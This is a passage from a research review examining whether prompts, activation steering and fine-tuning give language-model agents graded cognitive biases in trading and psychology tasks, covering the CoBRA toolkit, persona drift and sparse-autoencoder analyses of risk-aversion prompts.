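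The main difficulty is that models may interpret HOLD differently. If a model takes it to mean keeping its shares, it should choose HOLD less often after a loss, because the profile describes someone who gets out. A model that has worked out that HOLD means staying out of the market might choose it more often, to avoid a second loss. Both would be following the profile, but the test would count only the second as loss-averse.

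The test also can't detect the habit of holding on to losing shares, because exposure resets every day and no shares carry over. Even if they did, the right prediction would be uncertain, since Barberis and Xiong found that the theory behind loss aversion doesn't always predict this habit.

Ouyang and Sui's simulated market would allow a better test, because its agents keep shares from one round to the next and the researchers track each agent's average purchase price. The agents still showed the disposition effect after a statistical adjustment for their own price forecasts, so it is less likely that they sold only because they expected the price to fall back. Giving a loss-averse profile to some agents and no profile to others would show whether the profile changes how they treat shares that have fallen below their purchase price.

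### Rewording, examples and further training

Wang and colleagues wrote two more versions of each profile, one with synonyms and one with rebuilt sentences. Results differed more between profiles than between wordings of the same profile in 15 of 16 comparisons, the exception being Qwen3-8B's returns on Apple. The content of a profile therefore usually matters more than its phrasing. Still, two wordings of one profile gave detectably different actions in 20 of 24 tests. When Qwen3-8B traded Apple, runs with the same wording differed on 9% of days, runs with different wordings on 32%, and runs with different profiles on 58%.

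A stereotype could pass this check as easily as a structured bias, because every version of the herding profile describes a trader who buys when prices rise, and every version of the overconfident profile describes the same recognizable character.

The worked example showed a day with mixed news, on which the overconfident trader bought, the loss-averse trader held and the herding trader sold. With this example, the profiles were clearly separated in all four models, but each profile also had a different action to copy. Wang and colleagues then tried an example in which all three traders bought. The loss-averse models still bought on no more than 5.2% of days, so they weren't simply copying. With an example in which the overconfident trader sold, the overconfident models chose SELL on 15 to 41% of days. An example can therefore weaken the habit of always buying, but with the first example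 Gemini still bought every day.

Step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect. It cut the standard deviation of returns for GPT-5.4-mini's overconfident trader on Apple from 15.4 to 6.2 points, but raised it for Gemini's loss-averse trader on Tesla from 26.3 to 43.1. Gemini's overconfident trader still bought almost every day.

Finally, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,202 examples in which GPT-4.1-mini chose the actions. The overconfident trader's entropy rose from 0.26 to 0.58, but the loss-averse trader now held every day. It learned this habit from the training data, where 813 of the 816 loss-averse labels were HOLD and none were SELL, so the result is weak evidence about whether training can prevent action collapse.

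### Does a profile fade?

In these experiments, every daily prompt included the profile, so its influence had no chance to fade. In a long conversation, a model may receive its profile only once, before a growing amount of other text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the instructions get less attention as the text grows.

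*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) followed seven models through conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models played eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, and either answered questions about themselves or handled ordinary requests, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The researchers inserted the same test questions at ten points in each conversation. The answers gradually became less like the character's and more like those of the same model without a profile, especially in the conversations about ordinary requests. All the conversations were well within the length the models could process, so lost text doesn't explain the change. These profiles described characters rather than biases, but a bias profile might fade in the same way.

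A benchmark from June 2026 tested whether the effect of a profile fades over time in a financial setting. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, traded one invented asset for 200 days in a flat market, a crash and a bubble. Each model was given an aggressive, a balanced and a conservative profile in turn. In one version the profile appeared only at the start, and in the other a short reminder followed each day's market data.

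Across 270 matched pairs of runs, the reminder had modest benefits on average in two of the three markets. In the flat market, agents with the reminder missed their target share of cash by 0.342, compared with 0.391 for agents without it. In the crash, agents' largest fall in wealth averaged 22.9% with the reminder and 26.2% without it. In the bubble, the reminder made decisions worse, lowering a score for rational trading from 85.9 to 78.4.

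The gap in losses during the crash grew 4.4-fold between the first and last quarters of the simulation. The benchmark's designers take this as a sign of fading, but a constant difference in behavior could have the same result. Suppose the price is down 5% after the first quarter and 22% by the end. If one agent puts 60% of its money into the asset at the start and another puts in 40%, and both leave it there, the first loses 3% and then 13.2%, while the second loses 2% and then 8.8%. The gap grows from 1 point to 4.4, although neither agent has changed its behavior. The flat market is better evidence of fading, because agents without the reminder were steady for the first half and then drifted from their targets.

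The reminder's effect also depended on the profile. In the flat market, it brought the conservative agent closer to its target in 17 of the 18 models and took the aggressive agent further from its target in 16. A neutral notice in the same position made little difference in the one model that received it, so the reminder's content probably matters more than its position. But the reminders were blunter than the original profiles. The aggressive one told the agent not to hesitate and to chase big wins, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of repeating a profile from the effect of strengthening it. Repeating the original text word for word would isolate the effect of repetition.

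A profile may also lose influence when the prompt includes a record of actual behavior. *Beyond Behavioral Accuracy* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had models predict the next day's trades of 80 people investing pretend money at real market prices. The prompts included a profile of each person's long-term habits and a list of their recent trades. Removing the profile lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy in predicting whether someone would trade by 0.23 points, while removing the recent trades lowered it by 23.49 points. Removing the profile also changed 60.4% of the model's lists of shares to buy or sell. But removing any other kind of information changed more than half the lists too, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

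The profiles used by He and colleagues summarized real behavior and overlapped with the recent trades, so removing one would probably matter less than removing a bias profile. Still, Wang and colleagues' prompts contained almost no trading history, so little else in them could weaken the profile's effect. A harder test of persistence would give the bias profile once, keep the whole trading record in the prompt, and measure how far the choices still differ from the baseline after 100 days.

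## Setting the strength of a bias by number: the CoBRA toolkit

A dose-response test needs a bias that researchers can raise in small steps, and Yee and Koh reported only two settings of each bias. Liu, Shang and Jin (2025), in *Programmable Cognitive Bias in Social Agents*, present CoBRA, a toolkit that lets a researcher choose a bias level on a scale from 0 to 4. It then adjusts a model until the model's answers to a classic psychology experiment match that level. In most tests the bias rose fairly steadily with the setting, which is better evidence of a graded response than the trading studies provide. But a model could often match the requested level by giving a stronger or weaker version of the same answer, so the bias could be graded and still be a fixed habit.

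### The shopkeeper and the economist

Liu and colleagues first piloted ordinary profiles. One described John Lin as a pharmacy shopkeeper with a wife, a son and several neighbors, and another described him as an economics professor. A third condition had no profile. They expected the economist to be less sensitive to framing, as trained experts tend to be.

The question came from the "Asian disease" problem, in which a disease will kill 600 people unless someone acts. Program A "will save 200 people", and Program B "will result in 400 people dying". The outcomes are the same, so an unbiased agent has no preference. Each profile answered 15 such questions ten times in each of four models, giving 150 answers per condition. Answers scored from +2 (a strong preference for the positive wording) to −2 (a strong preference for the negative wording). The table shows what the paper calls net bias,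 apparently the average score multiplied by 100.

| Model | No profile | Shopkeeper | Economist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68.0 | 59.3 | 63.3 |
| Gemma2 9B | 19.3 | 41.3 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 56.7 | 34.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 60.0 | 62.0 | 28.7 |

The economist scored below both the shopkeeper and the no-profile condition only in GPT-4o Mini, and the evidence for that difference is weak. Liu and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is reliably smaller than some margin (here 50 on the table's scale). In the other three models, the economist was equivalent to both comparison conditions. The test didn't establish equivalence in GPT-4o Mini, but that doesn't show that the conditions differ. Given the reported spread of the answers, an ordinary t-test would give p-values of about 0.07 against no profile and 0.055 against the shopkeeper.

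The two profiles also differ in more than occupation, although the paper says that only the profession changed. The printed shopkeeper text describes John Lin in the third person, while the economist text begins "You are John Lin". A model might take on the second character more readily.

Answers under the same profile varied significantly between models, and Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary descriptions are unreliable. But the models differed most with no profile (a chi-squared statistic of 43.8, against 31.0 for the economist and 26.3 for the shopkeeper), so much of the variation probably comes from the models themselves. The pilot is fair evidence that a job title is a poor way to set a framing bias. Neither profile mentions framing, though, so the pilot doesn't test a profile that describes the bias.

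### A score from 0 to 4

CoBRA measures a bias with the Cognitive Bias Index. Each question has five possible answers, worth from 4 points for the most biased to 0 for the least. If P_i(j) is the probability that the model gives the answer worth j points to question i, the index over n questions is

index = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_j j × P_i(j).

The paper's example has two questions:

- Question 1: 4 × 0.40 + 3 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.05 = 2.95
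- Question 2: 4 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.15 + 1 × 0.10 + 0 × 0.05 = 3.00

The index is their average, 2.975. Liu and colleagues read the probabilities directly from open models. For closed models, they ask each question ten times and count the answers. They also shuffle the order and labels of the options. Models that behave very differently can have the same index. For example, a model that always picks the middle answer scores 2, and so does one that picks each of the two extremes half the time.

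The toolkit covers four biases, with two experiments for each. The authority effect is giving extra weight to what authorities say, the bandwagon effect is much the same as herding, and confirmation bias is favoring information that supports an existing belief.

| Bias | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Authority effect | Milgram obedience: rate a claim made by an authority | Stanford prison: play a guard or manager who faces disobedience |
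| Bandwagon effect | Asch's lines: rate a claim that everyone else in the room accepts | Hotel towels: decide whether to do what most guests do |
| Confirmation bias | Wason selection: say how to test a rule about cards | Biased information: say which articles to read on a disputed topic |
| Framing effect | Asian disease: compare two wordings of one outcome | Insurance: compare two wordings of an everyday choice |

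A model tuned on one experiment may have learned only how to answer that experiment, so the second experiment tests whether the bias is general. If it is, a level set on one experiment should also appear on the other.

Some pairs test this better than others. The Milgram version asks whether the model believes a professor, while the Stanford version puts the model in charge. Trusting experts and being a strict guard are different tendencies, though the word "authority" applies to both. If one setting raises both, the cause could be a stereotype of an authoritarian person.

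Some versions also lack a control. The Milgram and Asch questions never present the claim on its own, so an agent that agrees with everything would get the maximum score on both. Measuring an authority effect requires asking about the same claim with and without the professor.

Of CoBRA's questions, the framing ones differ most from the human experiments they are based on. In the original framing experiment, one group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Another group faced the same choice described in deaths, and the framing effect was the difference between the groups' willingness to gamble. CoBRA presents both wordings together and offers no gamble, so it measures a preference for positive wording. The answer options also refer to "the positively framed option", which reveals to the model what the experiment is about.

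### Three ways to set the level

The simplest method is to tell the model to pretend to have a bias "at level [L]% out of 100%". The instruction defines the two ends of the scale and specifies that each step adds exactly 5%. For the authority effect, 0% means never trusting authority figures and 100% means always trusting them. The slides for a talk on the toolkit, *CoBRA*, use a different wording: "Your tendency to comply with authority figures is 65 out of 100". This describes obedience instead of trust, and it doesn't define the ends of the scale. Researchers have also used percentages for risk aversion.

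The second method changes the model's activations, which are the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. It looks for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to the bias:

1. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, write scenarios that could trigger the bias. Liu and colleagues keep only the most extreme answers to them.
2. The target model processes each scenario in three conditions: with an instruction to pretend to have the bias, with no instruction, and with an instruction to pretend not to have it. Call the activations h⁺, h⁰ and h⁻.
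3. Subtraction gives two differences, h⁺ − h⁰ and h⁰ − h⁻.
4. A principal component analysis of all these differences finds the direction, v, that accounts for most of their variation.
5. Liu and colleagues select the 15 layers in which v best separates biased from unbiased contexts.
6. While the model answers, they add λv to the activations in those layers, where λ sets the strength. In a second version, "projection", the amount added also depends on how far the activations already point along v.

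Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a model may treat an order to always trust authority figures as one. The activations h⁺ then include the beginnings of a refusal, so h⁺ − h⁰ contains both the bias and the refusal. Adding this difference could make the model refuse more often instead of deferring more. Liu and colleagues include the second difference to dilute the refusal.

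This is only a partial remedy. Write b for the shift caused by the bias, r for the refusal and i for the effect of getting any instruction to pretend. Then

h⁺ − h⁰ = b + i + r,

h⁰ − h⁻ = b − i.

Both differences contain b, but the analysis picks out whatever varies or weighs most, which could be i or r. Step 5 guards against a direction consisting only of i, which couldn't separate the two kinds of instruction because both produce it. It doesn't guard against a refusal direction, which could separate them because only one kind provokes refusals.

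Huang and colleagues ran into the instruction problem in their study of bias directions. When only one of two conditions included a debiasing instruction, a classifier distinguished the conditions with over 99% accuracy, but only by detecting the instruction. The researchers then gave both conditions instructions of the same form. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, avoid such instructions. They compare activations on questions where a misleading cue changed the model's answer with activations where the model resisted the cue. Their direction therefore comes from errors the model actually made, while CoBRA's comes from a model told to pretend to be biased.

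The third method is light fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters. Liu and colleagues train one copy of the model on biased answers and another on unbiased ones. They subtract the second copy's parameters from the first's and add λ times the difference to the original model. The training answers are extremes such as "I completely agree", so this method could also teach the model to agree in general.

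### Does the bias rise step by step?

Liu and colleagues tested all three methods on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters each. They measured monotonicity with a rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if every increase in the setting raises the index. They measured smoothness by the average change in the index from one setting to the next, and by how much the size of that change varies. The table averages the results over all eight experiments.

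| Measure | Numbered instruction | Activations, linear | Activations, projection | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity (ρ) | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Average change per step | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Variation in the size of steps | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Range of the index | 2.57 | 2.10 | 1.84 | 1.86 |

The numbered instruction covers the widest range but is the least regular. The index moves 0.18 points per 5% step, which adds up to 3.6 points over twenty steps. Its range is only 2.57, so it must sometimes fall when the percentage rises. The instruction also worked on four closed models on the Milgram questions. Claude Sonnet 4 had a ρ of 1.00 and a range of 3.00, and GPT-4o-mini had a ρ of 0.98 and a range of 2.32.

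Descriptions in words did much worse. Liu and colleagues tried instructions ranging from "no authority bias" to "extreme authority bias", and similar series for the other biases. The average range was below 0.26, and ρ was below 0.7 in most experiments. This matters for the trading studies because all their profiles are verbal. However, the numbered instruction also defines the behavior at each end of the scale, so the comparison doesn't show that numbers work better than words. Keeping those definitions and replacing the percentage with "slightly" or "strongly" would show how much the number itself contributes.

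A model could also pass this test by matching the percentage in the instruction to a point on the answer scale. The answers to the Milgram questions run from complete agreement to complete disagreement, so if the instruction sets trust in authority at 75%, the model can pick "I mostly agree". A series of coin-toss bets would be harder to pass this way, because the model would have to turn the percentage into a minimum acceptable prize and apply it to different stakes.

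Liu and colleagues checked whether the percentage changes the model's internal state as well as its answers. On the Milgram questions, higher percentages moved the activations further along v, with a ρ above 0.90. This shows that the number affects the model's internal state, but it is weaker evidence of a bias, because v came from instructions to pretend.

The weakest results were for the Wason task, where ρ was 0.66 for the numbered instruction and 0.43 for projection. The projection figure has a standard deviation of 0.94 across the four models, which is possible only if the setting worked backwards in at least one of them. The design of the question may partly explain these results. In the printed example, the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and the cards show A, 4, K and 7. The right cards to turn over are A and 7, because only they could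 disprove the rule. But CoBRA has the model say whether it would look for confirming or disconfirming cases instead of picking cards, and A could turn out to be either.

### Does the level carry over?

For framing, Liu and colleagues took settings from the insurance questions and applied them to the Asian disease questions, using ten personas. The rank correlation between the two indexes averaged 0.965 with the linear method and 0.998 with projection. These figures are less impressive than they look, because two indexes that both rise whenever the setting rises have a rank correlation of 1, whatever the cause and however different their levels. The two experiments also use the same five answers, so a rule such as "prefer the positive wording this strongly" would carry over even if the model had no sensitivity to gains and losses.

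The personas had little effect on the bias scores, which typically varied by less than 5% of the average across personas at a given setting. Liu and colleagues count this as a strength. It helps a researcher who wants to choose each agent's bias independently of its background, but it would be a drawback in a simulation that relies on the backgrounds to produce different degrees of bias.

Liu and colleagues compared the models on all four biases, setting the level on one experiment of each pair and comparing the models on the other. The variance between models averaged 0.043, against 0.187 in the comparison conditions. This is a reduction of 77%, or about half in standard deviation. The method should help anyone who wants to repeat a simulation with a different model, though the test may slightly overstate the benefit, since two of the four models are versions of Qwen3-8B.

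Whether the model reasons before answering can also change the result. On the Stanford questions, reasoning changed Mistral 7B's bias level by up to 0.68 points under the numbered instruction, and none of the eight settings passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.5. The activation methods passed this test at every setting. Temperature mattered much less, and varying it between 0.1 and 1.0 changed the average index under the numbered instruction by at most 0.12.

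### Does raising one bias move another?

CoBRA controls one bias at a time, and Liu and colleagues leave combinations to future work. They report no test for off-target effects, though it would be easy to raise each of the four biases in turn and record the results of all eight experiments. The Milgram and Asch questions are the obvious ones to compare. Both ask how far the model agrees with claims such as "The Earth is flat", so a setting that only made the model more agreeable would raise both scores.

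Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that such effects are likely. They studied seven biases caused by misleading cues, such as a user saying which answer they believe is right, or a false record in the prompt of the model's own earlier answer. The models included the same versions of Llama and Mistral. In Llama, subtracting a bias's own direction restored the correct answer in 29.2% of the cases where the cue had changed it. Subtracting the direction for a different bias restored 21.9%, and subtracting a random direction restored 0.8%. The figures for Qwen were 18.5%, 13.3% and 4.4%.

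So a direction for the wrong bias had nearly three quarters of the effect of the right one. This happened in Llama even though the directions were almost at right angles on average, which means directions that look separate can have overlapping effects.

Huang and colleagues found even less specificity in two models with around 70 billion parameters. Directions learned from one family of biases reduced the study's score by 0.14 for that family and by 0.13 for other families. Random directions reduced it nearly as much. Some of the apparent control may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction, so CoBRA's directions also need to be compared with random ones.

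Both studies mainly removed biases from models, and adding biases may work differently. Gupta and colleagues raised the rate of a bias by at most 7 percentage points when they pushed models toward it, but lowered the rate by up to 42 points when they pushed models away from it.

### A simulated news feed

Liu and colleagues also tried CoBRA on a task without multiple-choice answers, a simulation based on a Facebook experiment in which users who saw more negative posts wrote more negative posts themselves. The simulation shows each agent between 0 and 15 negative posts and asks it to write one, and a separate program scores how negative that post is. Five agents had bandwagon levels from 2.55 to 3.13, set through their activations. Four others had only a verbal description of their bandwagon effect as none, little, some or much.

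The agents with verbal descriptions behaved much alike, and the differences between them followed no stable order. Among the CoBRA agents, those with a higher bandwagon level responded more strongly to the negative posts. This is the paper's best evidence of a structured bias, because the agents wrote freely and their behavior depended on both the setting and what they had seen. Prompts might still be able to do the same, since no agent was given the numbered instruction.

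The five levels also span only 0.58 points of a 4-point scale. All the posts from the prepared collection were negative. A mostly positive feed would test whether the setting makes agents follow the crowd or only makes them adopt negative moods more readily. An agent that follows the crowd should become more cheerful when most of the feed is cheerful.

### What tuning to a test can establish

Liu and colleagues define a bias functionally, as how strongly a cue such as an authority or a majority shapes what the agent does. They accept that a higher authority score could reflect stronger role-play or greater obedience to instructions, and they don't claim to reproduce the human mechanism. This is reasonable, since a bias can be structured without having a human mechanism.

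But the experiment used for tuning can't show that a bias is structured, because the toolkit adjusts the model until it reaches the target score. A fixed habit of agreeing, set to the right strength, would reach the same score. Evidence of structure has to come from situations that weren't used for tuning, and the second experiment in each pair is useful only if the same habit would fail it.

Liu and colleagues could get a better test from their Milgram questions, which combine five authorities with 15 claims. Some claims are plainly false, such as that the Earth is flat, and others are debatable, such as that cryptocurrencies are a scam. The index averages over all of them. Suppose that an agent with a moderate authority bias multiplies its odds on a claim by 10 when a professor endorses it. If it starts with 50% belief in the cryptocurrency claim, its belief rises to 91%. If it starts with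 odds of a million to one against a flat Earth, the odds are still 100,000 to one against. A habit of agreeing with authorities would raise agreement with both claims, and reporting the index separately for each kind of claim would show the difference.

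## What a risk-aversion prompt changes inside the model

A questionnaire can detect only the off-target effects its questions cover. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, looked for these effects inside a model by telling it to be more risk-averse and measuring which financial concepts became more or less active. The activity of many concepts besides risk aversion changed, and the instruction could even make the model choose the less valuable of two equally risky projects. That choice is their best evidence of an off-target effect. The internal changes are harder to interpret because a model has to process the words of an instruction whether or not they affect its decision.

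Risk aversion means choosing an uncertain payoff over a certain one only if the uncertain payoff is higher on average. Unlike loss aversion, it applies even when no outcome is a loss.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a model processes text, each layer updates a long list of numbers that carries information forward. The list has 3,584 numbers in Gemma-2-9B, the small open Google model that Chen and colleagues studied. The model has to represent far more than 3,584 concepts, so each concept is a pattern across many numbers. Because each number belongs to many patterns, looking at one number reveals very little.

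A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that rewrites this list as a much longer one, in which most entries are zero. Here the longer list has 131,072 entries, called features. Write r for the original list and z for the features. The network computes

z = f(W₁r + b₁),

and then tries to rebuild the original from the features:

r̂ = W₂z + b₂.

Training adjusts the weights W and b to minimize ‖r − r̂‖² + c‖z‖₀. The first term measures the error in the rebuilt list. The second counts the active features, and c sets the penalty for each one. The network therefore learns to describe each state of the model with a few features, and ideally each feature stands for roughly one concept, such as bonds or dividends. The language model doesn't change. Google DeepMind had already trained the autoencoder that Chen and colleagues used.

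The features come without names, and most have nothing to do with finance. Chen and colleagues chose 46 economic topics, including Risk Aversion, Hedging and Fixed Income, and had a GPT model write phrases that a financial journalist might use about each. They ran the phrases through Gemma and scored each feature on each topic, with higher scores for features that were both active on the topic's phrases and selective for them.

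Suppose there were only three topics, and a feature had average activations of 8, 2 and 2 on them. The mean is 4, and only the first topic exceeds it, so that topic gets the full score of 8. If the activations were 8, 8 and 2, the mean would be 6 and the first two topics would exceed it equally, so each would get half of 8, or 4. Chen and colleagues assigned each feature to its highest-scoring topic. They discarded features that were too unselective or added little, which left 7,278.

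To check the labels, they raised the main features of each topic and asked Gemma for three financial concepts. Raising Derivatives features produced words such as "option" and "call", and most other topics also produced fitting words. This shows that the features influence what the model talks about, but not that a feature that responds to text about risk aversion also makes the model avoid risk.

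### Two ways to make a model more cautious

Chen and colleagues asked Gemma to choose between a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index and US government bonds (Treasuries). The question described the fund as riskier, with a potentially higher return. Gemma had to answer 1 for the fund or 2 for the bonds, and the experimenters read the probability of each answer directly from the model.

In one version, they added an instruction to be 10%, 20% or some other percentage more risk-averse than normal. In the other, they left the question alone and changed the model's internal state to

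r + αd,

where d is the direction that the autoencoder associates with one risk-aversion feature, and α is the strength of the change. CoBRA's activation method uses a similar formula, but gets its direction from contrasting instructions.

Feature steering and prompting both made Treasuries more likely. Steering raised the probability gradually, while prompting moved it in jumps, even when the percentages were between −10% and 10%. The same happened with a choice between a technology startup and a municipal bond fund. Prompting also produced jumps in GPT-5.5, a far larger model.

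This comparison favors steering, because Chen and colleagues set the steering scale using the choice probability itself. A steering strength of 50% means the α that should, by a linear estimate, move the probability halfway to 1. If the model starts with a 40% probability of choosing Treasuries, the target is 70%. On such a scale, the probability should rise fairly steadily with steering strength. The percentages in the prompts were not similarly calibrated.

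Theory also predicts a jump for a single choice. Suppose an investor values the fund at its extra expected return minus γ/2 times its variance, where γ measures risk aversion. If the extra return is 6% a year and the standard deviation is 18%, the investor prefers the fund whenever γ is below 2 × 0.06/0.18², or about 3.7, and switches completely once γ passes that point. A graded bias becomes visible only over many choices with different terms.

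Another of their experiments comes closer to this. Gemma classified about two million news alerts as good or bad for a company's share price, while Chen and colleagues made it more or less optimistic. Some alerts are clearly good news and others are borderline, so mild pessimism should change only the borderline cases. The table shows the percentage of alerts that Gemma classified as positive. (The settings are raw values of α for steering and percentages for prompting, so the two columns aren't comparable row by row.)

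| Setting | Feature steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 58.4 | 0.0 |
| −50 | 61.6 | 0.2 |
| −30 | 64.2 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 67.6 | 67.6 |
| +30 | 70.2 | 84.8 |
| +50 | 72.0 | 83.2 |
| +100 | 77.4 | 92.6 |

Telling Gemma to be 30% more negative had practically the same effect as telling it to be 100% more negative. It called almost everything bad news, which is close to action collapse. This is much better evidence than the choice of fund that the model responds to the kind of instruction and very little to the number. But CoBRA's numbered instruction did produce a fairly graded response, perhaps because it defined both ends of the scale and the questions had five possible answers.

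### What else the prompt changed

Chen and colleagues compared the features under the original fund question with those under an instruction to be 100% more risk-averse, and added up the changes within each topic. Risk Aversion rose most, but other topics also changed, including Passive Investing and Beta (how strongly a share moves with the market). They call these other changes "concept leakage", and the largest was about half the size of the change in Risk Aversion.

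Some of it may be harmless, or even appropriate. A more cautious investor has good reason to consider how far a fund falls when the market falls. Words about risk will also activate related features just by being in the prompt. Two control prompts would help, but Chen and colleagues report neither. One could say that the question comes from a course on risk aversion, without telling the model to be risk-averse, and the other could give an unrelated instruction of the same length.

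Work on the same model suggests that reading about risk and choosing between risks involve different internal patterns. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) took one direction from the difference between Gemma's activations for words such as "danger" and for words such as "safety". They took another from 3,000 choices Gemma made between pairs of gambles, by finding the activations that best predicted which gambles it favored. After each choice, they kept the chosen gamble and replaced the other.

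Zhu and colleagues tested both directions on four choices, such as one between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. The direction derived from the words had little effect, but the one derived from Gemma's choices made the model clearly more or less willing to gamble. So a prompt could activate a lot of risk vocabulary inside the model without changing its decisions much.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested which internal changes matter in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They had Llama-3.1-8B divide 100 units of money with a stranger under two profiles that differed in one word. The "generous" model gave away 49.1% on average and the "selfish" one 22.1%. With no profile, the model gave 46.4%, so the selfish profile accounted for most of the difference.

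Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find the 2,048 features most strongly associated with the change of profile. They then kept the prompt fixed and replaced these features' values with those from the other profile. Replacing just 655 of the features had nearly the full effect on giving, while replacing the other 1,393 had little effect. Many of the changes in Chen and colleagues' list could also have had little influence on the model's choice, because the list doesn't separate the changes that affected the choice from those that didn't.

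### Two questions that risk aversion should not affect

Chen and colleagues' invariance tests don't depend on any interpretation of the features. In their project question, Project Alpha has a net present value of $12 million and Project Beta has one of $7 million. Net present value is what a project's future income is worth today, minus its costs. They specify in the question that both projects carry exactly the same risk, so any investor who wants more money should choose Alpha, however risk-averse they are.

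The bond question is whether bond prices rise or fall when the central bank raises interest rates. The correct answer is that they fall, and it does not depend on anyone's taste for risk. A bond that will pay $105 in a year is worth $100 when the interest rate is 5%, but only about $99.06 when the rate is 6%.

Prompting changed both of Gemma's answers from correct to wrong. Gemma switched to the $7 million project once the instruction to be more risk-averse was strong enough. The internal scan that accompanies the wrong answer to the bond question was made with the opposite instruction, to be 100% less risk-averse. Feature steering left both answers correct at every strength tested.

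During the project error, the features for Capital Budgeting and Cost of Capital became less active, while those for Beta and Hedging became more active. During the bond error, activity moved from Fixed Income and Monetary Policy toward Regulation and Asset Allocation. Chen and colleagues conclude that this kind of leakage changed the decisions, but they show only that the changes and the errors occurred together. A test like Zhang and colleagues' would restore the Capital Budgeting features while keeping the risk-aversion prompt, and check whether Gemma returned to the $12 million project. The Beta features may also have become more active partly because the model was about to choose the wrong project, which is called Project Beta. Calling the projects North and South would avoid this problem.

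The project error looks like a bias-specific stereotype, in which a cautious investor settles for the smaller, more modest option. The order of the answers could also have contributed. All four printed investment questions list the risky asset first and the safe one second. The wrong project is also listed second, and the wrong bond answer, which came with the instruction to be less risk-averse, is listed first. A simple association between caution and the second answer would produce all of these shifts. This explanation isn't especially likely, since the model received each question separately, but swapping the answers would be an easy way to rule it out.

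The bond error may reflect gaps in Gemma's knowledge as much as the effect of the prompt. In another experiment, with no steering or risk instruction, Gemma wrongly wrote that a rush to buy Treasury bills would push up their rates. Higher demand raises a bill's price, which lowers its rate. If Gemma was already unreliable on how prices and rates are related, even a small disturbance might have changed its answer.

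Steering may also have passed the tests because the model already strongly favored the correct answers. Suppose that steering multiplies the odds of the second answer by 20 on every question. If the two answers start out equally likely, the probability of the second rises from 50% to 95%. But if the model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of Project Alpha, steering only lowers them to 50 to 1, and the model still chooses Alpha 98% of the time. A feature that pushed toward the second answer on every question could therefore pass the project test. A fairer comparison would choose a prompt and a steering strength that have the same effect on the fund question, then report how far each shifts the odds on the project question.

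### Which objections the tests answer

The wrong answers largely rule out the possibility that the extra activity was just a harmless trace of reading the prompt's words about risk, because the decisions would then have stayed correct. But the errors don't show that every topic on the list was a harmful side effect, and most of the changes may still have been irrelevant.

Another objection is that steering looks precise because it adds the direction of one feature, which should have little effect on the other features at that layer, whatever the model does next. Chen and colleagues chart topic changes only for prompting. It would be fairer to scan a later layer, after the effects of both steering and prompting have had a chance to spread. The invariance tests help because they measure the model's final answers, though the problem of unequal strength remains.

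Other experiments show that internal changes can have broad effects too. Zhu and colleagues derived their steering direction from gambles for money, but it also affected what Gemma wrote about dishonest behavior. When steered toward risk, the model described stealing a cable TV connection as "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts. Huang and colleagues found that steering against judgment biases lowered Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over 25 unrelated benchmarks, although much weaker steering barely affected Llama-3.3-70B. Chen and colleagues' method may have fewer side effects because it steers a single autoencoder feature, which neither of these studies did.

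Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, reports that many of the autoencoder features chosen for steering captured things like punctuation, and that constant steering often made a model repeat single words. Chen and colleagues' two-answer questions would not reveal that kind of damage. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that, with better labels, autoencoder features steered much better than earlier work had suggested, but still slightly worse than prompting on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods.

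The invariance tests can't establish that the chosen feature represents risk aversion. Its label on Neuronpedia, a public catalog of features, is "avoidance and caution in various contexts". A generally cautious model should pass the tests too, because it should still choose $12 million over $7 million at equal risk and correctly answer how bond prices move. Separating general caution from risk aversion would require questions where caution matters but financial risk doesn't, such as whether to tell a friend an awkward truth. The tests also don't distinguish risk aversion from loss aversion, but the earlier choice between a sure $40 and a coin toss for $100 or nothing would.

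The evidence from other models is limited. The GPT-5.5 experiment covers the jumps in investment choices, not the spread to other topics or the invariance tests. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's internals, but they can ask it about the two projects and compare its answers with and without the prompt. A much stronger model might well keep choosing the $12 million project. Testing a profile that describes an investor would also be useful, because "100% more risk-averse" is a strange instruction and may have distorted Gemma's answers in ways an ordinary description would not.

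The scan also casts doubt on models' explanations as evidence. Chen and colleagues asked Gemma which topics mattered to its economic forecasts and compared its answers with the topics that contributed most internally. The two agreed only partly, and for four of the forecasts the correlation was not significant. The trick scenarios for the eight investor biases often required the model to give the right reason for its choice, but if Gemma is typical, a good explanation is weak evidence of how a model reached its decision.

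### Do different biases have separate internal directions?

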